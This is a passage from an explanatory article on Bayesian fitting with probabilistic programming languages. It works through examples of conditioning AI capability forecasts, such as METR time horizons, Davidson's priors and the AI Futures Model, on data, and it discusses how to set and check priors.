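# Probabilistic programming languages for forecasting: fitting models to data with Stan, PyMC, NumPyro and Turing.jl

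## What fitting a model to data adds to simulating it

A probabilistic programming language, such as Stan, PyMC, NumPyro or Turing.jl, is a language for writing statistical models. The user writes a program in which some quantities are random and supplies the observations. The software's general-purpose inference engine then computes how probable each value of the unknown quantities is, given those observations. Forecasters have applied Bayesian models of this kind to elections, epidemics and business data, and more recently to progress in AI.

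Many forecasts come from simulating a model without fitting it to data. To estimate when a threshold will be crossed, a forecaster can choose a range for each input, draw values from those ranges thousands of times, and report the spread of the results. This method, called forward Monte Carlo simulation, is useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies, but its output depends on those assumptions alone. Fitting adds a comparison with data, which shifts probability towards the input values that make the observed data more likely.

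### The time horizon

The worked example in this section uses the time horizon, a measure of AI capability from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the system solves half the time. To estimate it, they fitted a curve to each system's successes and failures:

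probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so the probability of success is one half.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system works on them. Systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

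If the horizons of leading systems double at a constant rate, they form a straight line on a logarithmic scale against release date. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. With a larger suite of 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for systems released since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The slope of this line is better known than any single point on it, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every system's horizon together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the points are statistical estimates, not direct measurements. They note that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential pattern is an empirical finding.

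### One model, run forward and then conditioned

The following example is constructed. Suppose that the leading AI system has a time horizon of exactly 10 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, the figure that Kwa and colleagues use for a month of human work. The unknown quantity is g, the number of doublings per year. Before looking at the data, the forecaster gives g a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between one and three doublings a year. A measured trend would show g with some error, whose standard deviation is 0.3. In pseudocode:

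```
g      ~ Normal(2, 1)           # doublings per year
slope  ~ Normal(g, 0.3)         # what a measured trend would show
years  = log2(167 / 10) / g     # time until a 167-hour horizon
```

The symbol "~" means "draw from". *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of model as a stochastic simulator, in which each run produces one possible world, including the measurements an observer there would make. Such a model is also commonly called a generative model.

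Going from 10 to 167 hours takes log₂(16.7) = 4.06 doublings, so the waiting time is 4.06 / g years. The middle 80% of g values run from 0.72 to 3.28, which gives waiting times from 5.7 years down to 1.2. In about 2% of runs, g is negative and the horizon never reaches 167 hours. The program also draws a slope in each run, but the forecast doesn't use it.

Now suppose that the forecaster obtains a measured slope of 2.8 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.3. These numbers are close to METR's estimate for systems since 2023, converted from days per doubling. The program needs one more line:

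```
g      ~ Normal(2, 1)
slope  ~ Normal(g, 0.3)
years  = log2(167 / 10) / g
observe slope = 2.8
```

One can imitate the last line by hand by running the first program 10,000 times and discarding every run whose simulated slope is more than 0.05 from 2.8. About 285 runs remain, and their values of g cluster around 2.73. A less wasteful method keeps all the runs and weights each one by how probable the observed slope is given that run's g. A run with g = 2.0 then counts about one thirty-fifth as much as a run with g = 2.8. According to *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026), conditioning by such weights is the dominant approach in languages including Stan and PyMC, although it can produce ill-defined programs. In a model as simple as this one, it agrees with the textbook rule.

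### Bayes' rule

That rule is Bayes' rule. Write θ for the unknown quantities and y for the data:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

The term p(θ) is the prior, the distribution given to the unknowns before using the data. The term p(y | θ) is the probability that the model gives to the data if the unknowns have the value θ; as a function of θ, it is the likelihood. The result, p(θ | y), is the posterior, and replacing the prior by the posterior is what statisticians call conditioning. The denominator averages the likelihood over the prior:

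p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

It does not depend on θ, and it serves only to make the posterior probabilities add up to one.

When both the prior and the measurement error are normal, the posterior has a simple formula. The precision of a distribution is one divided by its variance, so the prior has precision 1/1² = 1 and the measurement has precision 1/0.3² = 11.1. Precisions add, so the posterior has precision 12.1 and a standard deviation of 1/√12.1 = 0.29. Its mean is the average of the prior mean, 2, and the measurement, 2.8, weighted by precision, which is (1 × 2 + 11.1 × 2.8) / 12.1 = 2.73. The measurement has eleven times the weight of the prior, so a forecaster with a somewhat different prior mean would have reached nearly the same posterior mean.

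| | Forward simulation | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings per year, g | Normal(2, 1) | about Normal(2.73, 0.29) |
| Median time to 167 hours | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 80% range | 1.2–5.7 years | 1.3–1.7 years |

Fitting the model to data narrows the range of plausible growth rates almost entirely at the slow end. The data make growth of one doubling a year very unlikely, while growth much faster than three doublings a year was already unlikely under the prior.

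This narrow range holds only if growth stays exponential at a constant rate. The program treats g as constant, so the posterior doesn't account for changes in the growth rate over time. Such changes are plausible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four trend shapes fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation to 167 hours had an 80% interval about two years wide, but they attributed most of their uncertainty to possible future changes in the trend and to whether the test tasks resemble real work, neither of which the interval covered.

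The exact 10-hour start is another simplification. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 2.73 doublings a year, reaching 167 hours would take 1.8 years from the bottom of that interval and half a year from the top. The choice of starting point alone can therefore change the forecast more than the entire fitted range does.

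Later measurements suggest that the rate may have changed as well. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent systems had reached tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year. That rate is just above the top of the example's 95% range. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, so this is not a clean test of the earlier slope, but it shows how quickly a tight posterior can start to look overconfident.

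METR's headline estimates come from maximum likelihood rather than Bayes' rule. For each system, METR chooses the single pair of h and β under which the observed results are most probable. It then obtains intervals by refitting the curve to randomly resampled tasks and attempts. In a research note on these modelling choices, METR lists a fully Bayesian version among the reasonable changes it had not yet made. A model can therefore be fitted to data without Bayes' rule, but a Bayesian fit adds a probability distribution over the unknowns, which a forecaster can use directly in a prediction.

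### From unknown quantities to future observations

A forecast usually concerns something that people will later observe, and observations have noise of their own. The posterior predictive distribution accounts for both kinds of uncertainty. For new data y′ that depend on the old data only through θ, it is:

p(y′ | y) = ∫ p(y′ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

*Computational statistics using the Bayesian Inference Engine* (2012) describes how to simulate the posterior predictive distribution by repeatedly drawing a value of the model's parameters θ from the posterior and then drawing new data from the model with that θ.

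In the constructed example, uncertainty about g alone gives an 80% range of 52 to 86 hours for the true time horizon one year from now. METR's intervals for a single system often span a factor of two in both directions, and adding measurement error of that size widens the range for the measured horizon to about 40 to 112 hours. A forecaster who compared the measured horizon with the narrower range would too often conclude that the model had failed.

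Replacing the posterior with the prior in the same integral gives the prior predictive distribution, which *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes as a way to check whether a model's assumptions are plausible before fitting. Forward Monte Carlo simulation draws from this distribution too. In the example, it gives 15 to 108 hours for the measured horizon after a year. Forward simulation is therefore Bayesian forecasting with no data yet, and a forecaster can start with it and add observations later without rewriting the model.

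The prior has to reflect what the forecaster knew before seeing the measurements, as *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) sets out. A forecaster who took the prior mean of 2 from METR's older trend line and then conditioned on METR's newer one would count some of the same AI systems twice.

### Why most posteriors need sampling

There is a simple formula for g because a normal prior and normal errors combine into another normal distribution. If either one isn't normal, the integral p(y) generally has no closed form. With one unknown, a computer can still easily approximate it by evaluating prior times likelihood at 100 values of g and adding up the results. But a model that gives each of METR's 228 tasks its own difficulty and each of 26 AI systems its own ability has 254 unknowns, and a grid with 100 values for each would need 10⁵⁰⁸ points.

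Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the grid by moving randomly among the possible values of θ, spending more time where the posterior is high. In its simplest form, the sampler proposes a random step from its current value to a nearby one and computes prior times likelihood at both. If the product is higher at the new value, the sampler moves there. If it is lower, the sampler moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stays where it is for another turn. In the example, a step from g = 2.5 to g = 2.7 always goes ahead, while the reverse step goes ahead 72% of the time. The posterior at each value is this product divided by the same p(y), which cancels out of the ratio, so the sampler never has to compute it. After enough steps, the visited values behave like draws from the posterior, although neighbouring draws resemble each other, and the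 forecaster can read medians and ranges directly from them.

*Probabilistic programming for birth-death models of evolution using an alive particle filter* (2019) credits the method to Metropolis and colleagues in 1953 and Hastings in 1970. Sampling by random steps becomes slow when a model has many unknowns. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the usual choice in all four languages for models with continuous unknowns, uses the gradient of the posterior to move further with each step.

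### From BUGS to Turing.jl

The idea of using programs to represent probabilistic models dates from 1978, according to *Modular probabilistic programming with algebraic effects* (2024). BUGS, which researchers at the Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge began in 1989, was the first such language to spread widely among statisticians. Its name is short for Bayesian inference Using Gibbs Sampling. Gibbs sampling is a form of MCMC that redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Users described a model, and BUGS set up the sampling.

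Chris Fonnesbeck started PyMC in 2003 to bring this kind of modelling to Python. A group around Andrew Gelman and Bob Carpenter at Columbia University released Stan in 2012. Stan combined Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients the sampler needs, and PyMC later adopted the same approach. Hong Ge, Kai Xu and Zoubin Ghahramani presented Turing, written in the Julia language, in 2018. Uber's AI group released NumPyro in 2019. It runs on JAX, a Google library that compiles and differentiates numerical Python code.

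These languages mainly save labour. According to van de Meent and colleagues, most of the effort in a Bayesian analysis used to go into writing a new inference algorithm each time the model changed, which discouraged people from trying a second model. Researchers who fit unusual models by other means still have to do this kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian, for instance, implemented their own fitting algorithm and approximated its integrals numerically to obtain maximum-likelihood estimates from METR's data.

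### Missing data and wrong models

An inference engine can only work with the data and model that the forecaster supplies. METR's task suite of early 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It later marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite. A Bayesian fit to the same data could represent that uncertainty more fully, but its estimates of how AI systems would do on 100-hour tasks would depend on the prior and the assumed shape of the curve. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to fitting and checking models, treats collecting more data as a frequent part of the work. It also warns that a wrong model can pass a predictive check if it overfits the observed values.

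METR's research note shows how a wrong model can mislead. The analysis changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the system succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better than the real ones, the estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives failure on very easy tasks a probability near zero, so a few real failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which moves the 50% point out to longer tasks. Computing a posterior for h and β would not by itself have fixed this, because Bayes' rule moves probability only among the curves that the model allows, all of which were logistic here.

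## Deciding whether to fit: why AI timeline models mostly carry assumptions forward

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when AI systems will reach some milestone, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. Most of them are forward simulations. Data still play a part, because forecasters look at measurements when they choose the inputs, but the part varies a good deal from model to model. Roughly, a forecaster can:

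- choose every input range by judgement and run the model forward
- set some parameters so that the model reproduces today's values, such as the current growth rate
- revise parameters by hand when new evidence arrives
- condition the whole model on data and obtain a posterior

Only conditioning on data provides a rule for how much each input should change in response to evidence. Without it, forecasters use their own judgment, and two people who see the same measurement can revise the same input by very different amounts without either making an identifiable mistake.

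### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra drafted the biological anchors report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Using the human brain as a reference point, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution, then projected when developers would have that much. Cotra counted better algorithms as extra computation, and the combined quantity is called effective compute in later models. The median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

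This model is close to a pure forward simulation. Nobody could check its central input, the computation required, against an observation, because no such system existed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in the assumed biological efficiency can shift the forecast by decades.

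Other inputs could be measured. Computation and algorithms both improved faster than Cotra had assumed, and Sarma and colleagues cite analyses in which newer trend data bring the central estimates of such models to around 2030. People re-ran the models with new numbers, but a forecaster who had treated the growth rates as unknowns could have updated them from each year's data.

### An update on years without AGI

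The model in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is at the other end of the scale, with a real posterior but almost no data. Davidson asked what someone should believe about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they knew how much effort had gone into AI research and that the research had not yet produced AGI. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

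In the simplest version, each calendar year since 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched the field, is a trial with the same unknown probability of success. The prior for that probability is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers fix its shape: q, the chance of success on the first trial, and k, the number of "virtual successes", which controls how slowly the estimate moves. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

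P(success on next trial | n failures) = 1 / (1/q + n/k)

The formula is the mean of a beta distribution updated on n failures. Before any trials, the distribution has parameters k and k/q − k, so its mean is q. Each failure adds one to the second parameter, so after n failures the mean is k / (k/q + n). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the effect of k. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, then 100 failures reduce it to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

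Setting q to 1/2 and k to 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession, 1/(n + 2). Davidson rejected this choice because it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. Based on earlier ambitious technologies, Davidson preferred a first-trial probability of about 1 in 300. After 65 years without success, the annual chance falls only to 1 in 365, which gives a 4% probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Laplace's rule gives 20% after the same 65 failures.

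Davidson also defined trials by growth in research effort, which raised the estimate from 4% to 8%, and by growth in computation, which raised it to 15%. To combine the three definitions, he gave each an initial weight of 30%, left 10% for AGI being impossible, and multiplied each weight by the probability of the observed failures under that hypothesis. Under the calendar-year definition above, 65 straight failures have a probability of 299/364, or 82%. If AGI is impossible, failure is certain, so that hypothesis gains a little weight. The central estimate was 8% by 2036, and other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

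The calculation follows Bayes' rule, but its most influential input is the first-trial probability, which Davidson chose by analogy. Fitting a model doesn't guarantee that the data will have much influence on the answer.

### The AI Futures Model and a smaller alternative

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary as well. The original version estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a level the group thought sufficient, and adjusting for changes in computing power, human labour and how much AI itself speeds up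 research.

The authors acknowledged that only some of the parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjusted the model's output. Eli Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo pushed the dates back by a year.

Two of the guessed inputs are especially important. One is the time horizon that would amount to full automation of coding. Kokotajlo was unsure whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would take a 100-year horizon. The other is a growth parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, reported in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026)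 that this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kokotajlo's own comparison, switching between faster-than-exponential and plain exponential growth with everything else fixed changed the date by five years.

Kwa therefore built a model with 8 parameters in place of the AI Futures Model's 33, and left the time horizon out. Its core is two equations:

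S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ its rate of growth, L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that METR fits to task results. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so as f rises, the same staff get more done. Software then improves faster, which raises f again. The exponent β represents how each further improvement gets harder to find, which slows this loop.

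Kwa matched this model to the present by setting software efficiency to grow fivefold a year in January 2026 and f to between 0.25 and 0.5 at that date, which corresponds to a speed-up of between 1.33 and 2 times. The other ranges are educated guesses, such as the assumption that effective compute has to rise by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to take automation from 50% to 73%. The median date for 99% automation was in 2032, and the inputs that affected it most were β and v, which sets how quickly greater capability becomes greater automation. Matching today's values rules out models that are wrong about the present, but it can't distinguish between values of β that give the same results for January 2026 and different results afterwards.

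### Revising the model by hand

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of the changes behind these shifts look much like parameter estimation. After METR released a new version of its measurements and evaluated more AI systems, the two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

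Kokotajlo made a different kind of change when he cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. That saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a constant four-month doubling time. The revision may well have been sensible, but another forecaster can't check whether a factor of three was the right response, because no equation links how impressive a system seems to the horizon at which coding becomes fully automated.

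Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, tried to reduce the model's dependence on this threshold by adding two other ways to anchor it:

- Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast it is growing. These settle the shape of the model's automation curve, and the capability level of an Automated Coder follows from the curve.
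- Revenue enters through a fitted exponential relationship with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single capability scale that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on this scale. The authors then guess what revenue would accompany an Automated Coder.
- The time-horizon anchor stayed available, with its judged threshold.

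Each author gave the three anchors weights based on opinions about the methods, and the overall forecast is the weighted mixture of their date distributions. Davidson's weights instead changed according to how well each version had predicted the record. A longer series of uplift and revenue figures would allow the same treatment here.

The anchors agreed closely, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, but their own forecasts still differed. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles ran from April 2030 to October 2070. All three used the same model and largely the same evidence, so most of the gap comes from their assumptions.

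Halstead also reweighted the model's runs. The model gave about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Going by those two dates alone, runs that reach the milestone before 2030 would each count 0.86 times as much as before, and runs that reach it after 2035 about twice as much. Halstead used the reweighted runs to forecast when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The arithmetic is the same as in conditioning, but the weights came from Halstead's judgement rather than the probability of an observation.

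### Reweighting with data

A constructed example shows what changes when the weights come from data. It uses a simple model from the August update, in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no speed-up, so uplift minus 1 is the part due to AI. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, so uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings.

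Suppose that the forecaster considers three doubling times, 3, 5 and 8 months, with prior weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Six months later, a survey shows that uplift minus 1 has gone through 1.0 doubling, with a standard error of 0.5. If each doubling takes d months, the model implies 6/d doublings in that time, and the likelihood is proportional to:

exp(−(1.0 − 6/d)² / (2 × 0.5²))

Multiplying by the prior weights and rescaling so that they add up to one gives the posterior weights:

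| Months per doubling | Prior weight | Doublings implied in six months | Relative likelihood | Posterior weight | Months to a 19-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 21.2 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 34.0 |

The mean wait, counted from the start of the six months, rises from 22.3 months to 24.8, of which 18.8 remain. Most of the increase comes from the survey making a three-month doubling time unlikely. The survey does little to distinguish a five-month doubling time from an eight-month one, because their predictions after half a year differ by less than the measurement error.

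The survey doesn't change the 19-fold threshold. In the median case of the full AI Futures Model, an Automated Coder has an uplift of 32, which would require a 31-fold rise. A forecaster who gave 20 and 32 equal weight before the survey would still have to do so afterwards, since both imply the same progress over the first six months. Yet raising the uplift from 20 to 32 lengthens the mean wait by about four months, to 28.9 months, which is more than the survey changed it.

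This separation holds only if the forecaster treats growth and threshold as independent. In the uplift version of the full model, the capability level of an Automated Coder follows from today's uplift and its growth, so new uplift data would change it. But the data would change it only through the assumed shape of the automation curve, whose far end is well beyond anything measured.

### The November 2026 filter

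Three months later, the AI Futures Project conditioned its model on an observation based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They left the model and its parameter distributions unchanged and selected the simulated runs that matched this figure.

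Selecting runs in this way is conditioning by rejection. The remaining runs gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, while simple extrapolations without the filter gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the filtered date later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than in most of the runs that matched the November figure alone. A single measurement fixes the level but leaves the growth rate fairly open, so adding an earlier one can change the forecast a great deal.

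The filtered date calls for caution because the observation is noisy. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A filter reflects this uncertainty only if it also keeps runs with accelerations some way from 1.7 and gives them less weight.

The other reason is that the model had made the observation very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 such runs would reach it, so the new forecast depends on the extreme tail of the guessed distributions, where small differences in shape matter most. Such a surprising result also suggests that something in the model may be wrong, which filtering cannot repair. Lifland and colleagues looked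 for the fault in both the parameters and the structure, and reached no strong conclusion.

They nonetheless all concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra, too, now relies more on measured progress than on comparisons with the brain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) responds to the same METR assessment and argues that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

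### How good are the reasons for not fitting?

Timeline models can be fitted to data even though nobody has ever observed an Automated Coder. The data can be on any quantity that the model connects to the event, such as uplift or revenue, and Davidson's calculation uses the event's absence as evidence. But the final dates can't be checked without an outcome, so the calibration of a posterior for 2030 is as untested as that of a guess. Calibration means whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to judge it.

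A more serious difficulty is that the decisive parameters are barely identifiable, meaning that their possible values fit the kind of data available almost equally well. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the growth parameter behind the range from 2028 to 2049. Current growth rates are much easier to estimate. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well several curves predicted held-out data on four capability measures, and found strong evidence of a recent acceleration in three of the measures.

 

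This is a good reason to expect a modest gain from fitting, but not a reason to avoid it. Where the data carry no information about a parameter, its posterior equals its prior, so readers can compare the two to see which inputs the data changed. But if a forecaster calls the whole model "fitted", readers may mistake the date of full automation for a finding when it still depends on a guessed threshold. It seems better to fit the growth rates and report the resulting dates separately for several thresholds.

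Short series have a similar effect. Anthropic's staff surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which would mean that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because one of the AI models involved was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo settled on 5 months after deferring partly to colleagues. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low. With so few figures, a fitted model would need a prior for the bias in self-reports, and its posterior would be wide, though that would accurately reflect what the surveys show. The stronger argument against fitting is the effort it takes. Kwa built and wrote up the eight-parameter model in about 15 hours, and fitting 33 parameters to a handful of survey results could take far longer for little gain.

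Kwa would ideally have tested the model on data from before 2026, but thought this was probably infeasible. The model mainly describes the effect of automating AI research, and AI did little of that before 2025. Old data can therefore be used to test the assumed growth of computing power, but not the feedback loop. Forecasting intermediate quantities is a quick way to test the loop. For example, a relevant measurement was available within three months of Kokotajlo's August forecast distribution for the speed-up in November, and the forecast did badly against it.

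Forecasters can count evidence twice even when they revise parameters by hand. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 influenced both the estimated doubling time and Kokotajlo's threshold. In August, Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting uplift parameters for the full one, so the agreement between anchors is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The November filter has a similar problem, because the authors chose their parameters in August, when they already knew something about uplift in May. A fitted model at least requires the forecaster to list the observations and state which priors predate them.

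Finally, many readers want to change the inputs themselves, and the AI Futures Project's website lets them. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) reports that setting the doubling time to one month, with the other inputs at their defaults, brings the Superhuman AI Researcher to January 2027. The website computes the consequences of that input without checking how well it agrees with earlier data. In a fitted model the parameters constrain one another, so changing one alone may produce a combination that the data rule out. Forecasters can keep the inputs adjustable by publishing the simulated runs with their prior probabilities and likelihoods. A reader can then substitute a different prior and recompute the weights, as in the uplift example, without running the simulator again.

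## Setting priors and checking what they imply

A probabilistic program needs a prior for every unknown quantity. Where data are scarce, the prior decides much of the forecast. A range that looks reasonable on its own can also have strange consequences inside a model, so statisticians set priors in a loop:

1. Ask someone with relevant knowledge for ranges on quantities they can judge.
2. Convert the ranges into probability distributions.
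3. Simulate data from those distributions alone, before using any observations.
4. Compare the simulated data with known limits and with history.
5. Revise whatever produced implausible results, and simulate again.

Asking and converting is known as prior elicitation. Simulating and comparing is a prior predictive check.

### From judgements to distributions

An expert can give ranges for a model's parameters or for quantities people can observe. *Prior knowledge elicitation*, a 2021 review by Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, reports that most research has concentrated on parameters, even though many parameters mean little outside their model. Few people have an opinion about β, the steepness of METR's success curve, but someone might be able to estimate how often a system with a two-hour time horizon would succeed at ten-minute tasks. If the answer is 85%, β must be about 0.7.

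Converting a range into a distribution is usually simple. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that time horizons currently double every 2.5 to 9 months. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, suits a positive quantity with a long upper tail. Its median is √(2.5 × 9) = 4.7 months, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(9/2.5) / (2 × 1.28) = 0.5. The forecaster can then ask whether the expert agrees with implications they did not state, such as a 3% chance that doubling takes over a year. Mikkola and colleagues recommend asking the expert for more figures than the distribution needs. The answers will probably conflict a little, and a distribution that compromises between them tends to represent the expert better than one that matches a few of them exactly.

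Software can convert an expert's judgements into a prior. *bayprior* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, turns a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 10 points into a beta distribution with a 95% range of 17% to 56%. There is often no formula for converting judgements about observable quantities, so the Python package *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) uses simulation. It tries a prior, simulates the quantities the expert was asked about, measures the mismatch with the expert's answers and adjusts the prior to reduce it. *PriorWeaver* (2025) lets analysts build a hypothetical dataset instead of stating probabilities. The paper also lists PreliZ among the earlier tools that show users what their priors predict.

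### Simulating data from the prior

Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, estimated air pollution around the world by calibrating satellite readings against 2,980 ground monitors. They first tried priors of a kind that some statisticians recommend as vague, and the data simulated from them were impossible. The intercept's prior, for instance, had a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Because the model worked with logarithms, a shift of one standard deviation multiplied or divided the predicted pollution by more than 20,000.

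Satellite readings are known to be reasonably accurate, so Gabry and colleagues centred the new priors on an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. These priors still occasionally produced concentrations above 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, far beyond anything expected. The researchers accepted this because they wanted a prior that gives some probability to extreme but plausible data and none to completely implausible data. They suggest looking through simulated datasets one by one, like a flip book. For a forecast, that means plotting individual trajectories as well as the median and range. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that common plots can mislead when their hidden assumptions fail. A chart that silently drops infinite values would be a bad way to inspect the models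 below.

When data are weak, a flat prior can be a strong and wrong assumption because it treats every possible effect size as equally likely. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, reanalysed a survey of about 3,000 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior gives a 99% chance that the difference is real and an even chance that it exceeds 8 points. However, the share of girls among births varies little between populations, with known differences of around half a point. A prior with a standard deviation of half a point reflects this and reduces the estimate to 0.2 points.

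All these checks happen before fitting. *Bayesian Workflow* distinguishes them from posterior predictive checks, which simulate from the fitted model and so also test how well it fits real data.

### Priors that go wrong together

Gelman and colleagues stress that checking priors one at a time isn't enough, because their joint behaviour matters. The half-Cauchy, a popular prior for a standard deviation, has a very heavy tail. With a scale of 1, it gives a value above 50 only about 1.2% of the time, but in a model with 50 such parameters, nearly half of all simulations contain at least one value that large. Their rule of thumb is that the heavier the tail on one part of a model, the less ambitious the rest can be.

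Growth models can go wrong with only two parameters. Suppose that the first doubling of a time horizon takes d months and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is:

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

The horizon therefore becomes infinite at a finite date, after ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that date is 45 months away. Starting from 15 minutes, and counting 2,000 working hours to a year, the horizon grows as follows:

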